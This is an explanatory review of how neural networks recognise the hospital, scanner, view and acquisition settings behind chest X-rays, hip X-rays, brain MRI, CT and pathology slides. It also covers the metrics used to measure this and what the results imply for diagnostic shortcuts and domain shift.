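# Neural networks identifying scanner, hospital and acquisition settings from medical images

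## How a medical image carries traces of the machine and hospital that made it

Medical images differ from one hospital to the next because the patients, machines, settings and staff habits differ. Neural networks trained on such images can often identify from the pixels alone which hospital, scanner or imaging protocol produced an X-ray, an MRI or CT scan, or a digitised tissue slide. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to sort chest X-rays by hospital system. On images held back from training, it correctly identified 99.95% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York.

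A *site* is the hospital, department or study centre where staff made an image. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026), which covers brain MRI from several research centres, counts the scanner, the scan settings and the people each centre recruited as parts of the site label. *Acquisition settings* are the choices staff make when they take the image, such as the X-ray dose or the patient's position. An *acquisition signature* is any pattern in the image that reveals the device, the settings or the site. If a network can detect a signature, the image contains one, but separate evidence is needed to show whether a network trained to diagnose disease uses it.

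### From the patient to the stored file

To make a chest X-ray, a tube sends a beam through the patient onto a detector. The tube voltage, in kilovolts peak (kVp), sets how penetrating the beam is, and so the contrast between bone and soft tissue. Hospitals choose their own settings. Teaching notes from the Reading Hospital School of Health Sciences (2022) specify 90 kVp for a bedside chest image that checks the position of a central line in a patient 24 cm thick, plus or minus 2 kVp for each centimetre thicker or thinner. Fixed chest units commonly run well above 100 kVp. Scattered X-rays fog the image, so many units hold a grid of thin lead strips in front of the detector to absorb them. Under the same notes, students may leave the grid off one maker's portable units because software suppresses the scatter instead, though the software is unlikely to leave exactly the same texture as a grid.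 The detector also adds grain, which depends on its pixel size, its sensitivity and the maker's calibration.

The X-ray beam spreads out from a point, so an object's magnification depends on its distance from the source and the detector. *Reliably calibrating X-ray images required for preoperative planning of THA* defines magnification for hip replacements as the source-to-image distance divided by the source-to-object distance. The technologist also narrows the beam with metal shutters, a step called collimation, which leaves straight borders whose position varies with local habit. A small metal letter in the corner of the field marks left or right, and its shape and placement differ between hospitals.

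Before a radiologist sees an image, the manufacturer's software remaps the grey levels, sharpens edges and evens out the bright and dark regions, and each vendor does this differently. The hospital then archives the image in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, which stores the pixels with a header of technical fields. One field specifies whether the lowest pixel value means white (MONOCHROME1) or black (MONOCHROME2), and software that ignores it will show some images as negatives. Zech and colleagues came across inverted images at Mount Sinai, where the inpatient wards used Konica Minolta portable units and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with air in white and with distinctive text about the side of the body and the portable scanner. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand, after a network had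 already separated the two departments without a mistake.

People who assemble research datasets alter the images further. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) built *PadChest*, a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays. They excluded the MONOCHROME1 images and rescaled the brightness of the others using the display window in the header, where there was one. Another team could reasonably have inverted the MONOCHROME1 images and kept them. Lossy formats such as JPEG also discard fine detail in small square blocks, and reducing the detector's thousands of grey levels to 256 merges neighbouring shades. Two collections from identical scanners can therefore differ in fine texture.

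MRI leaves stronger traces, because its brightness has no fixed physical unit. The scanner measures radio signals from hydrogen nuclei as they relax in a magnetic field, and the strength of that field (commonly 1.5 or 3 tesla) changes both the relaxation times and the amount of noise. The receiving coil picks up nearby tissue more strongly than deep tissue, which produces a smooth shading across the image. Contrast depends on the repetition time between successive pulses and the echo time between a pulse and the measurement. The size of the voxels, the small blocks that make up the volume, determines how much neighbouring tissue blends together. Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* that different combinations of parameters, scanners and reconstruction settings can all yield images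 with the same label, such as "T1-weighted". The DICOM header normally records these choices, though in large archives it is often incomplete or inconsistent.

The order in which a scanner collects its measurements can also matter. *Foundation models* are networks pretrained on a large image collection and reused for many tasks, and an *embedding* is the list of numbers such a network produces for an image. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) plots two such models' embeddings of functional MRI scans from a seven-site dataset, and one site stands well apart from the others. It was the only site to use a particular GE scanner that collected data along spiral paths, while most of the others used Siemens scanners that collected data line by line. The equipment is probably the reason for the gap, but with only one such site, the effects of the manufacturer, the spiral paths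 and the people scanned there can't be separated.

CT brightness is better standardised, because scanners are calibrated so that water reads 0 and air −1000. The traces are therefore mostly in noise and sharpness. Noise falls with the square root of the dose, so a scan at a quarter of the dose is about twice as noisy. Thick slices average the tissue through their depth, which reduces noise but blurs small structures. The reconstruction kernel is the filter used to turn the raw measurements into a picture. A sharp kernel brings out edges in lung or bone but also increases noise, while a smooth one reduces noise and softens edges. A technologist can reconstruct one scan with two kernels and get two images with visibly different textures.

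A pathology slide starts as a thin slice of tissue that a laboratory dyes, usually with haematoxylin (blue-purple) and eosin (pink). The thickness of the cut, the age and strength of the dyes and the time in each bath all affect the colour. A slide scanner then photographs the glass through its own lens, lamp and sensor, applies its own colour correction, and compresses the image, because an uncompressed slide can take up gigabytes. Comparing images from two hospitals therefore mixes the effects of staining and scanning. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses the SCORPION dataset, which contains ten matched regions from each of 48 slides, all digitised on five scanners. The tissue and stain are the same in each copy, so any differences come from the scanning. These differences can also affect a model's predictions, and *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*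 (2025) measures how much the predictions for one specimen vary when only the scanner changes.

### Portable and fixed chest X-rays

Chest X-rays have two main frontal views, named after the direction of the beam. In the posteroanterior (PA) view, the patient stands with the chest against the detector and the beam enters from the back. In the anteroposterior (AP) view, the detector is behind the patient and the beam enters from the front. The American College of Radiology describes an upright PA image with a side view as routine practice. It reserves portable radiography, where staff bring a mobile unit to the bedside, for groups such as critically ill, postoperative, trauma and newborn patients. Portable images are normally AP because someone who cannot get out of bed cannot stand against a wall-mounted detector.

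The heart looks bigger on bedside AP chest X-rays. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* gives three reasons: the heart sits towards the front of the chest, so it is farther from the detector in an AP view; the tube is closer than the 180 to 200 cm usual for a PA image; and a very ill patient often cannot take or hold a full breath. If the heart is 8 cm from the detector and the tube is 180 cm from it in a PA image, the magnification is 180/172, or about 1.05. If those distances are 16 cm and 100 cm in a bedside image, it is 100/84, or about 1.19. A heart 13 cm across then casts a shadow of 13.6 cm on the PA image and 15.5 cm on the AP one. The outline of the chest also widens, so the ratio of heart width to chest width, which doctors normally expect to be no more than one half, rises by less than the heart width does.

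AP and PA images also differ in other ways. On AP images the shoulder blades overlie the upper lungs, according to *Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease*. Bustos and colleagues list shoulder blades clear of the lungs and an air bubble in the stomach among the landmarks of a PA image. Fluid around the lung forms a curved line at the bottom of the chest when the patient is upright, but spreads into a diffuse haze when the patient lies flat. Bedside images often show tubes and monitor leads, and the Reading Hospital notes instruct students to write "Portable AP Supine" or "Portable AP Erect" on the image.

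The way an X-ray was taken is evidence of how ill the patient is. At Mount Sinai, about 80% of the X-rays labeled as portable or not were portable, and most of those came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. In the Indiana collection that Zech and colleagues used for comparison, every image came from an outpatient. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) examined a public NIH collection in which a little over a third of images are AP (front-to-back). Among patients without fluid around the lungs, 38% of all images were AP, compared with 55% of the images the model got wrong. That pattern fits a model that uses the view as a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data without being a sign of the disease. It fits equally well with AP images, which are often taken at the bedside,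 being blurrier and harder to read.

### Site classifiers, probes and their scores

A *site classifier* is a model trained to predict the site, scanner or settings instead of a disease. Researchers can train a whole network, as Zech and colleagues did, or freeze an existing network and train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on its embeddings. A successful probe shows that the embeddings contain the information, but Rahbar lists three ways it could have got there: the network may have learned to extract it during pretraining, the architecture may preserve it even without training, or it may already be easy to detect in the raw image. Researchers can distinguish these by running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw image.

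Plain accuracy, the share of images a classifier gets right, makes a classifier look better than it is when some groups are much larger than others. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a linear probe identified the manufacturer of a chest X-ray machine, out of 15, with accuracy 0.857, and the institution, out of 37, with accuracy 0.466. Always choosing the most common manufacturer would give an accuracy of 0.319, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing, and always choosing the most common institution would give 0.203. The probe beat these baselines by 0.538 for manufacturer and 0.263 for institution.

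*Balanced accuracy* deals with lopsided groups by computing the accuracy within each class and then averaging over the classes. If 90 images come from one hospital and 10 from another, a classifier that always names the bigger one has an accuracy of 0.90 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50. The chance level still depends on the number of classes K, since constant or random answers average 1/K. Rahbar therefore rescales the score:

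d = (bAcc − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

with negative values set to 0. Guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. Take a balanced accuracy of 0.60. With six sites, chance is 0.167 and the corrected score is 0.433/0.833, or 0.52. For a two-way question such as the patient's sex, chance is 0.50 and the same 0.60 shrinks to 0.20. Without the correction the two results would look equally good.

The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual score for diagnostic models. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three diseased patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the diseased patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC of a site classifier can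 be calculated the same way, by comparing images from hospital A with images from elsewhere. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, it doesn't show whether the model's probabilities are accurate or what score a hospital should use as the threshold for flagging a patient.

### From recognition rates to a distance between hospitals

Recognition rates also give some indication of how much two collections of images differ. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest gap, over every possible set of images, between the probability that an image from hospital A falls in the set and the probability that one from hospital B does. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

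A site classifier supplies one such set, namely all the images it assigns to A. If it recognises A with rate a, an image from A lands in the set with probability a. If it recognises B with rate b, an image from B lands there with probability at most 1 − b. The gap is at least a − (1 − b), and the total variation distance, as the largest gap of all, can only be as big or bigger:

total variation distance ≥ a + b − 1

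With two sites, this equals the chance-corrected balanced accuracy. The rates for the NIH and Mount Sinai, 0.9995 and 0.9998, give a distance of at least 0.999. These rates are estimates from about 30,000 test images, but even at the lower end of their 95% confidence intervals, 0.9991 for both hospitals, the distance is still above 0.998, so in practice the two collections hardly overlap.

A total variation distance of at least 0.999 between the two hospitals' images makes a well-known kind of guarantee uninformative. Theory on *domain adaptation*, the problem of training a model on one distribution and using it on another, tries to bound the model's error on the second. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves that the error at the target is at most the sum of the error at the source, a distance between the two image distributions, and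 a term for any difference in how the two places assign labels. That distance is twice the total variation distance, so here it is at least 1.998. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) gives a simpler bound with a single total variation term, taken over images and labels together. If a model errs on 5% of cases at one hospital, this bound on its error at the other is at least 0.05 + 0.999, or 1.049. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so neither bound rules out a model that is wrong about every patient at the new hospital.

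Ben-David and colleagues recognised that this distance was too strict, because it covers every conceivable set of images, including sets on which no realistic model would concentrate its mistakes. They instead counted only the sets on which two models from a chosen class can disagree. Their new bound replaces the old terms with half of this new distance plus the lowest combined error that any single model in the class can reach across both places. The improvement can be large for simple classes of model but is small for deep networks, because a site classifier and a model that always answers "no" disagree on exactly the images assigned to hospital A. Half the new distance is therefore still at least a + b − 1. This applies to Zech and colleagues, who used the same architecture to recognise hospitals and to detect pneumonia. Later bounds offer no easy solution either, since most of the roughly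 two dozen that Redko, Morvant and colleagues tabulate in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) contain a term that cannot be estimated.

The theorems give only an upper bound on the error, so a diagnostic model may still perform very well at the second hospital even when that bound is too high to be useful. Suppose two hospitals' X-rays differ only in the shape of a metal letter in the corner. A site classifier can separate them perfectly and the total variation distance is 1, but a model that responds only to the lungs has the same error rate at both. Real data sometimes show a similar pattern. A pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained on NIH images did about as well on images from Indiana as on new NIH images, although their site classifier easily recognised both sources. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, however, so a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed.

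Even a short distance would not guarantee success, because the theorem also has a term for differences in labelling. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiology reports marked an image positive whenever a radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the one used for the NIH labels. The same model would have different error rates at two hospitals that used different labelling rules, even if their images were indistinguishable.

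## Identifying hospital, scanner and portable equipment from X-rays

The network that recognised NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays almost perfectly had only three sources to choose from. Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. They took DenseNet-121, a network already trained to classify everyday photographs, and trained it further on the X-rays, which they shrank to 224 × 224 pixels. They tested it on new images, and no NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training set and the test set.

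The network correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. The Indiana rate, 95.6%, was lower, perhaps because the network was trained on only about 2,700 Indiana images, compared with about 78,000 from the NIH and 30,000 from Mount Sinai. Balanced accuracy over the three sources was 0.985, or 0.978 after correction for the one-in-three chance of guessing right.

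The three sources differed in their patients as well as their equipment. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, against 47 at the NIH and 50 in Indiana. Fluid around the lungs was labeled in 46% of Mount Sinai's images, 12% of the NIH's and 4% of Indiana's. A network could use worn joints, monitor leads or a white haze at the base of the lungs as evidence that an image came from Mount Sinai. But patient differences alone could hardly explain how a network made only two errors in 8,388 images, because every large hospital also X-rays some younger and fairly healthy people. Most of the network's accuracy probably comes from differences in equipment, settings and how each source processed and stored its files.

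### Which parts of the image reveal the hospital

A network like DenseNet-121 passes an image through many layers of small filters. By the last layer the X-ray has become a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each holding the features of one region. The network normally averages the 49 cells and turns the average into one score per hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated the scores for each cell separately and converted them into a probability:

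P(NIH) = exp(Y_NIH) / [exp(Y_NIH) + exp(Y_MountSinai) + exp(Y_Indiana)]

Here Y is a cell's score for each hospital. A cell counted as decisive if its probability for NIH was at least 95%, which means that exp(Y_NIH) was at least 19 times the sum of the other two terms. Across 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were decisive, ranging from 21 to 49.

The corners of the image contributed most to identifying the hospital. In individual images, the network responded especially strongly to the metal letter that marks left or right. Corners also contain shutter borders, printed text and empty background, where detector grain and image processing show up without anatomy on top. Zech and colleagues thought the letters made the hospital trivial to identify, but concluded that the network did not need them, because most other regions also indicated the correct hospital.

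That conclusion is plausible, but the grid doesn't quite prove it. Each layer of filters combines information from neighbouring positions, so a cell in the last grid also responds to pixels far outside its own part of the X-ray. A letter in the corner could therefore contribute to the certainty of a cell over the lung. Distant pixels usually have little influence, so one small letter is unlikely to account for 35 decisive cells. The 95% is also the network's own estimate, and Zech and colleagues did not measure how often a single cell would be right. Training a new network on images cropped to the lungs, or with the corners covered, would be a more direct test.

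Some cues are visible to the eye. Jain and colleagues note that AP images in the NIH collection often have the word "AP" or "portable" printed on them. Networks can also identify which side of the body an X-ray shows. In *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs*, Filice and Frantz (2019) trained a network on images of nine body parts, using labels from the DICOM data that they checked for human error. It reached an AUC of 0.999, comparable to people. The metal letter marking the side is the obvious cue, although the anatomy may have helped too. In a frontal view of the knee, for instance, the thinner bone of the lower leg is always on the outer side.

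Covering up letters and text would remove only the cues people can see. Zech and colleagues suspected their network also picked up subtle differences in acquisition protocols, image processing and file compression. A person looking through a few hundred images is unlikely to notice a slightly different compression setting.

### The 100% result for hospital departments

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which Mount Sinai department an X-ray came from, and it made no mistakes. They used only portable X-rays for this task, so the result doesn't show that a network can distinguish portable X-rays from fixed ones. Of the 39,574 Mount Sinai images with a record of whether a portable unit took them, 31,838 were portable and 7,736 were from fixed units. The researchers used the 31,076 portable images with a known department, of which 28,841 came from inpatient wards and 2,235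 from the emergency department.

The network had to decide whether a portable image came from a ward or from the emergency department. It was right for all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency images in the test set. Always answering "ward" would have been right 92.8% of the time, so the result on the emergency images is more informative. The 95% confidence interval for the recognition rate on those images is 99.2% to 100%.

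The network had obvious cues, because the emergency department's Fujifilm images were negatives with distinctive printed text, unlike the wards' Konica Minolta images. A rule that checked only whether the air around the patient was white or black would probably have done just as well. The perfect score therefore reflects a difference in equipment and storage. It does not show whether a network could separate the two departments if they used the same machines, or whether emergency patients look different from ward patients. Pneumonia was more common among ward patients (41.1% against 32.8%), so the same cues also carried some information about the diagnosis.

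The network's 100% result can't be used as an estimate for other hospitals. A hospital that buys all its portable units from one company and stores every image the same way would have no such cue, while another could have an equally strong cue between two rooms on the same corridor if one had a newer detector.

### Scanner, manufacturer and hospital routine in hip X-rays

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested what else a network could detect besides the hospital. They used 23,557 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients in the Mount Sinai system, taken between 2008 and 2016 on 12 devices from four manufacturers. They tried to predict 20 variables from the images, including hip fracture and five patient variables (sex, age, body mass index, pain and a recent fall). The other 14 described the hospital's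 equipment and procedures, including the scanner model and manufacturer, department, technician, radiation dose, day of the week and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

Badgeley and colleagues put each X-ray through Inception-v3, a network trained on everyday photographs, without training it further on X-rays. The network turned each image into 2,048 numbers. They reduced these to the ten combinations that varied most across the images, which kept 68% of the variation, and fitted a simple classifier to the ten values to predict each variable in turn. They had already rescaled every image to the same average brightness and spread of grey levels, so a difference in overall brightness cannot explain the results.

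The image features predicted all 20 variables better than chance. They identified the scanner much more reliably than the fracture, with an AUC of 1.00 for scanner model and 0.98 for manufacturer, compared with 0.79 for order priority and 0.78 for hip fracture.

Badgeley and colleagues reduced every variable to two categories. For most variables with several categories, they kept the two most common and dropped the rest, and they split continuous variables, such as age, at the median. The AUC of 1.00 for scanner model therefore applies only to separating the two most common devices, which is easier than distinguishing all 12. The 0.98 applies to the two most common manufacturers.

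In a second analysis, Badgeley and colleagues included all the devices and didn't train a classifier to recognise them. They looked for the directions along which the 2,048 features varied most. The model of scanner explained 59% of the variation along the first direction and was the best predictor of eight of the first ten. When they plotted the images on a two-dimensional map that places similar images close together, the images clustered by device and then, within each device, by the side of the body. The network had been trained only on photographs, yet the scanner was the largest difference between hip X-rays in the features it produced.

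Order priority is the most surprising of the three top results, because the priority a doctor selects doesn't change what the detector records. The classifier must have used something correlated with priority. Urgent patients tend to arrive in the emergency department, which has its own X-ray rooms and machines, and they are more often frail or lying down. The best-predicted continuous variable was the year of the scan, with the images explaining 39% of its variation. This is probably because hospitals replace machines and update software, so recognising the device also gives a rough date.

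Badgeley and colleagues tested separately whether a fracture model uses these variables, by comparing patients with and without fractures who were otherwise similar.

### Bedside images and AP and PA views

Zech and colleagues suggested that a network might learn to associate portable images with pneumonia, but they did not measure how well a network could recognise a portable image. Several other results are closely related but do not answer this question.

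Frontal and side views are the easiest to tell apart, because the outline of the chest is completely different. Zech and colleagues had to separate them to clean their data, since the labels for Mount Sinai and Indiana were unreliable. They trained networks on 200 hand-labelled images from each source, and the networks correctly sorted 187 of 190 test images from Mount Sinai and all 102 from Indiana. A few hundred examples were enough for such an obvious difference, but this is little evidence of how well networks can separate AP from PA images, which are both frontal.

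Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A clinical validation of VinDr-CXR, an AI system*, tested a diagnostic system in a provincial hospital in Vietnam. The part of the system that detected abnormalities had been trained only on PA images, so the developers placed a PA classifier in front of it to reject everything else. This classifier was a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and it had an F1 score of 0.980 on 4,192 validation images. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms:

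F1 = TP / (TP + (FP + FN)/2)

TP is the number of PA images the classifier accepted, FP the number of other images it accepted, and FN the number of PA images it rejected. With 1,000 PA images accepted, a score of 0.980 corresponds to about 41 errors (FP + FN).

Nguyen and colleagues describe the "other images" as side views of the chest and pictures of other body parts that were included by mistake because of wrong DICOM tags. They don't list AP images among the negative examples. An AP chest X-ray is much harder to reject than a knee or a side view, so the 0.980 doesn't measure how well a network can tell AP from PA.

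When Bustos and colleagues assembled PadChest, they took view labels from notes that staff had typed into several different DICOM fields. They used an existing network to label the 20,367 images that had no usable note. They warn against using these automatic labels to train another view classifier. The second network would learn the first one's mistakes, and a test on the same labels would count those mistakes as correct.

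*Evaluating the impact of view position in X-ray imaging* (2025) suggests that AP and PA chest X-rays differ enough to separate without view labels. It described a method that clusters X-rays by their image characteristics alone, which produced one group of mostly PA images and another of mostly AP images. "Mostly" could mean anything above half, so this is evidence of a visible difference but doesn't show how accurately the method separates the views.

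None of these results measures how accurately a network separates AP from PA images, or portable from fixed equipment. A network could probably do both well, because the heart, shoulder blades, tubes and printed text differ so much. Bedside images are normally AP, but AP views are also common in children, and PadChest has a separate protocol for children up to three years old. A network that used the view to recognise portable equipment would wrongly label some of these children's images as portable. If a hospital's portable units all come from one company and its fixed units from another, a network could also get a perfect score for portability by recognising the manufacturer. A fair test would use images from the same manufacturer, or at least several manufacturers for each type of unit, and would hide the printed text.

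Such scores also depend on the test set's mix of views. According to *CLARiTy* (2025), 14,499 of the 25,595 images (57%) in the NIH collection's official test set are AP, compared with a little over a third in the whole collection. A classifier that always answered "PA" would be right nearly two-thirds of the time on the full collection but only 43% of the time on the official test set.

### Diagnostic scores for each view and manufacturer

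Researchers more often report how well a diagnostic model performs on each view. *Large Scale Automated Reading of Frontal and Lateral Chest X-Rays* (2018) trained separate models for each view. The average AUC across 13 chest diseases and a "no finding" label was 0.702 for PA images and 0.655 for AP images, which typically came from intensive care. The lower AP score may reflect blurrier images or sicker patients with several problems at once. The gap doesn't show that a network can recognise the view, and because each model was trained on a single view, training didn't require either to tell the views apart.

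*CLARiTy* used one model for both views, and its results weakly suggest that the view matters. Averaged over the diseases, the AUC was 0.803 for PA images, 0.786 for AP images and 0.808 for all images together. The combined AUC is higher than either of the others because it also compares diseased patients with AP images to healthy patients with PA images, and vice versa. If a model tends to give AP images higher scores, and disease is more common among AP patients, it will rank many of these mixed pairs correctly. But AP patients may also have more advanced disease that is easier to see. The combined AUC is only 0.005 above the PA AUC, and the paper warns that the analysis was not designed to compare subgroups.

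The same pattern appears between manufacturers, though in much less data. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the features of MedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images and text. It gives results for two groups of PadChest images, IDC and PMS, which appear to stand for the X-ray manufacturers Imaging Dynamics Company and Philips Medical Systems. For a collapsed lung, the AUC was 0.852 in the IDC group and 0.801 in the PMS group, but 0.875 overall. There were few positive cases, and the confidence intervals are wide. For an enlarged heart, the overall AUC of 0.905 lay between the two groups' scores of 0.917 and 0.893. Results like these can be a reason to examine a model more closely, but a direct test is still needed to find out whether it recognises the equipment.

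### A probe of 15 manufacturers and 37 institutions

The 2018 and 2019 results come from one hospital system or from three sources that differ in many ways. The probe in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, from July 2026, uses ReXGradient-160K, a collection of chest X-rays from 79 sites in three US health systems that records the manufacturer and institution for each image. The researchers took 20,000 frontal images from 13,721 patients and kept the manufacturers and institutions that had at least 20 training images, which left 15 manufacturers and 37 institutions. They fitted the probe on images from 70% of the patients and tested it on the others, so the test patients were new but their institutions were all in the training data.

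They ran the probe on the embeddings of 18 public models. Only two of these were built for chest X-rays. Seven came from pathology, one came from retinal photography, and most of the rest were trained on photographs or mixed collections. The accuracies of 0.857 for the manufacturer and 0.466 for the institution are averages over these models. On average, the probe closed 79% of the gap between always choosing the most common answer and a perfect score for the manufacturer, and 33% for the institution. Models trained on tissue slides or ordinary photographs can evidently carry a lot of information about X-ray equipment, as Inception-v3 did with hip X-rays.

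The researchers also tried replacing each image's embedding with its similarity to each of 1,024 reference X-rays from a hospital in Boston, which is known as a relative representation. The probe's accuracy fell to 0.631 for the manufacturer and 0.283 for the institution, but both were still higher than the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. The manufacturer therefore affects which reference X-rays an image resembles, even though none of the references came from the hospitals in the test.

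### Why the figures differ

The table below compares the results. The last column shows the score a classifier would get without using the image.

| Task | Possible answers | What the researchers trained | Score | Without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital system, Zech and colleagues | 3 | Whole network | Accuracy 0.998 | 0.707 |
| Ward or emergency department, Zech and colleagues | 2 | Whole network | Accuracy 1.000 | 0.928 |
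| Scanner model, Badgeley and colleagues | 2 | Simple classifier on fixed features | AUC 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Manufacturer, Badgeley and colleagues | 2 | Simple classifier on fixed features | AUC 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Manufacturer, *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* | 15 | Simple classifier on fixed features | Accuracy 0.857 | 0.319 |
| Institution, *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* | 37 | Simple classifier on fixed features | Accuracy 0.466 | 0.203 |

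The number of possible answers accounts for part of the gap. To name the right institution out of 37, a classifier has to rank it above the 36 others. If it confused the right institution with any one of the others only 2% of the time, and these errors were independent, it would be right with probability 0.98 to the power of 36, or about 48%. With three hospitals, the same classifier would be right 96% of the time. Real errors overlap, so the effect is smaller, but a classifier that scores 0.466 on 37 institutions can still separate most pairs very well.

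Hospitals in the same health system may also buy the same detectors, use the same settings and store images in the same archive. If ten hospitals shared all of these, a classifier that recognised the manufacturer perfectly would still have to guess which hospital an image came from, unless their patients or their staff's habits differed. That fits the much lower score for institutions than for manufacturers. By contrast, the three sources that Zech and colleagues used were unrelated hospital systems with separate archives, and one of them stored some images as negatives.

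The third difference is the training. Zech and colleagues adjusted the whole network to recognise hospitals, while the 2026 probe could only use the information kept in the 18 models' embeddings. Those embeddings may have lost fine grain or faint processing artefacts present in the images. Fixed features are not always a serious handicap, though. Badgeley and colleagues separated two scanners perfectly using just ten numbers from a network that had not been trained on X-rays, but they only had to tell apart the two most common devices, which may have been easy to distinguish.

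Some smaller details probably also lowered the 2026 scores. A few classes had only about 20 training images. The researchers also gave every class equal weight when they fitted the probe, which helps it recognise rare manufacturers but usually lowers overall accuracy because it makes more mistakes on common ones. Image size is unlikely to be a reason, since both teams reduced the chest X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels.

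These explanations are hard to separate because the studies differ in all these respects at once. Training a whole network on the 37 institutions would show how much the fixed features lose, and running the probe on the three sources from 2018 would show how much easier those were to identify. Until someone does this, the lower figures from 2026 shouldn't count as evidence that hospitals have become harder to identify or that newer models have discarded the information.

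### Source, view and agreement between models

*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* also examined whether different models place the same X-rays close together. For each image, the researchers counted how many of the ten closest images in one model's embeddings were also among the ten closest in another's. With 2,500 chest X-rays from six public collections, two models shared on average only 9.1% of these neighbours. A network with random settings shared 3.6% of its neighbours with the 18 models.

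The models agreed on the neighbours of some X-rays much more than on those of others. Of the characteristics tested, the collection an X-ray came from best predicted how far they agreed. It had an R², the share of the variation explained, of 0.483, compared with 0.359 for the view, 0.154 for the patient's sex and age, and 0.104 for the 14 medical findings.

The characteristics overlap, because each collection has its own mix of views, ages and diseases. When the researchers measured what each characteristic added to the other three, the source still contributed 0.138, but the view added only 0.017, sex and age 0.014 and the findings 0.007. So most of the view's apparent importance comes from its association with the source. One reason may be that the two Vietnamese collections in the sample had no recorded view, and the analysis treated "missing" as its own category. One of these collections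 consisted of children's X-rays, where agreement was 0.334, compared with 0.102 for PA images and 0.069 for AP images, so "missing" may have partly indicated that the patient was a child.

The high agreement on children's X-rays suggests that some of the source effect comes from differences between patients rather than scanners. Children's chests look so different from adults' that in most models the neighbours of a child's X-ray will be other children's X-rays, and because the sample contains few of these, different models will often have the same ones as neighbours.

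These R² values measure how much models agree. They don't show whether a diagnosis based on the embeddings depends on the source, or how strongly each model groups images by hospital. Two models could both group images by hospital and still disagree about which of a hospital's thousands of images are closest. In ReXGradient-160K, the researchers compared agreement on images from a single manufacturer with agreement on images from several, and found no difference for any pair of models after correcting for the number of comparisons. The manufacturer could still be identified from the embeddings 86% of the time.

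## Identifying scanner and protocol from MRI and CT scans

Brain MRI allows a stricter test of site recognition than the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues used, because researchers can match the people in two collections and process the scans until they look alike. Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019) did this in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, using scans from two British studies, Cam-CAN and UK Biobank. They took 296 people, including 146 women, from each study and matched the two groups by age. Both studies used 3-tesla Siemens scanners with 32-channel head coils, 1 mm voxels and the same type of T1-weighted sequence. However, the scanners were different models, and some timings differed slightly, such as the repetition time, which was 2,250 ms in one study and 2,000 ms in the other.

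Glocker and colleagues removed the skull from each image, corrected the smooth shading, aligned every brain to a standard template and rescaled the brightness inside the brain to the same average and spread. The remaining differences were hard to see. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on half the scans, tested it on the other half and then swapped the halves. It identified the correct study for 97.0% of the scans. When the alignment also stretched each brain to the template's overall size, accuracy rose to 98.8%. The researchers suspected interpolation, which calculates new voxel values from neighbouring ones, because it blurs each scan in a way that depends on the original grid.

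The random forest was also tested on maps of brain tissue, in which each voxel stores the probability of grey matter rather than brightness. It still identified the correct study for 80.2% to 96.6% of people, depending on the software that made the maps and how closely it warped each brain to the template. Scanner differences probably remain in these maps because the software finds the edge of the grey matter from the contrast between tissues, and a small change in contrast moves the edge.

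The same data show what can happen when identifying the study helps a classifier with its task. Glocker and colleagues trained random forests to predict sex from the stretched brains, after alignment had removed most of the difference in brain size. Accuracy was 79.7% when men and women were balanced across both studies. When all the women came from Cam-CAN and all the men from UK Biobank, identifying the study also identified the sex, and accuracy rose to 99.0%, almost the same as the 98.8% for identifying the study. A random forest trained on one study and tested on the other was only 73.7% or 62.2% accurate, depending on which study it was trained on.

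### From 17 studies to 41 sites

In *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020) tested whether site differences remain in ordinary anatomical measurements. They assembled brain scans of 35,320 people from 17 studies and used the program FreeSurfer to measure 55 brain volumes and the thickness of 70 areas of the cortex. A random forest trained on these 125 measurements identified the correct study for 71.5% of test scans. Chance would be about 7.8%, allowing for the studies' different sizes.

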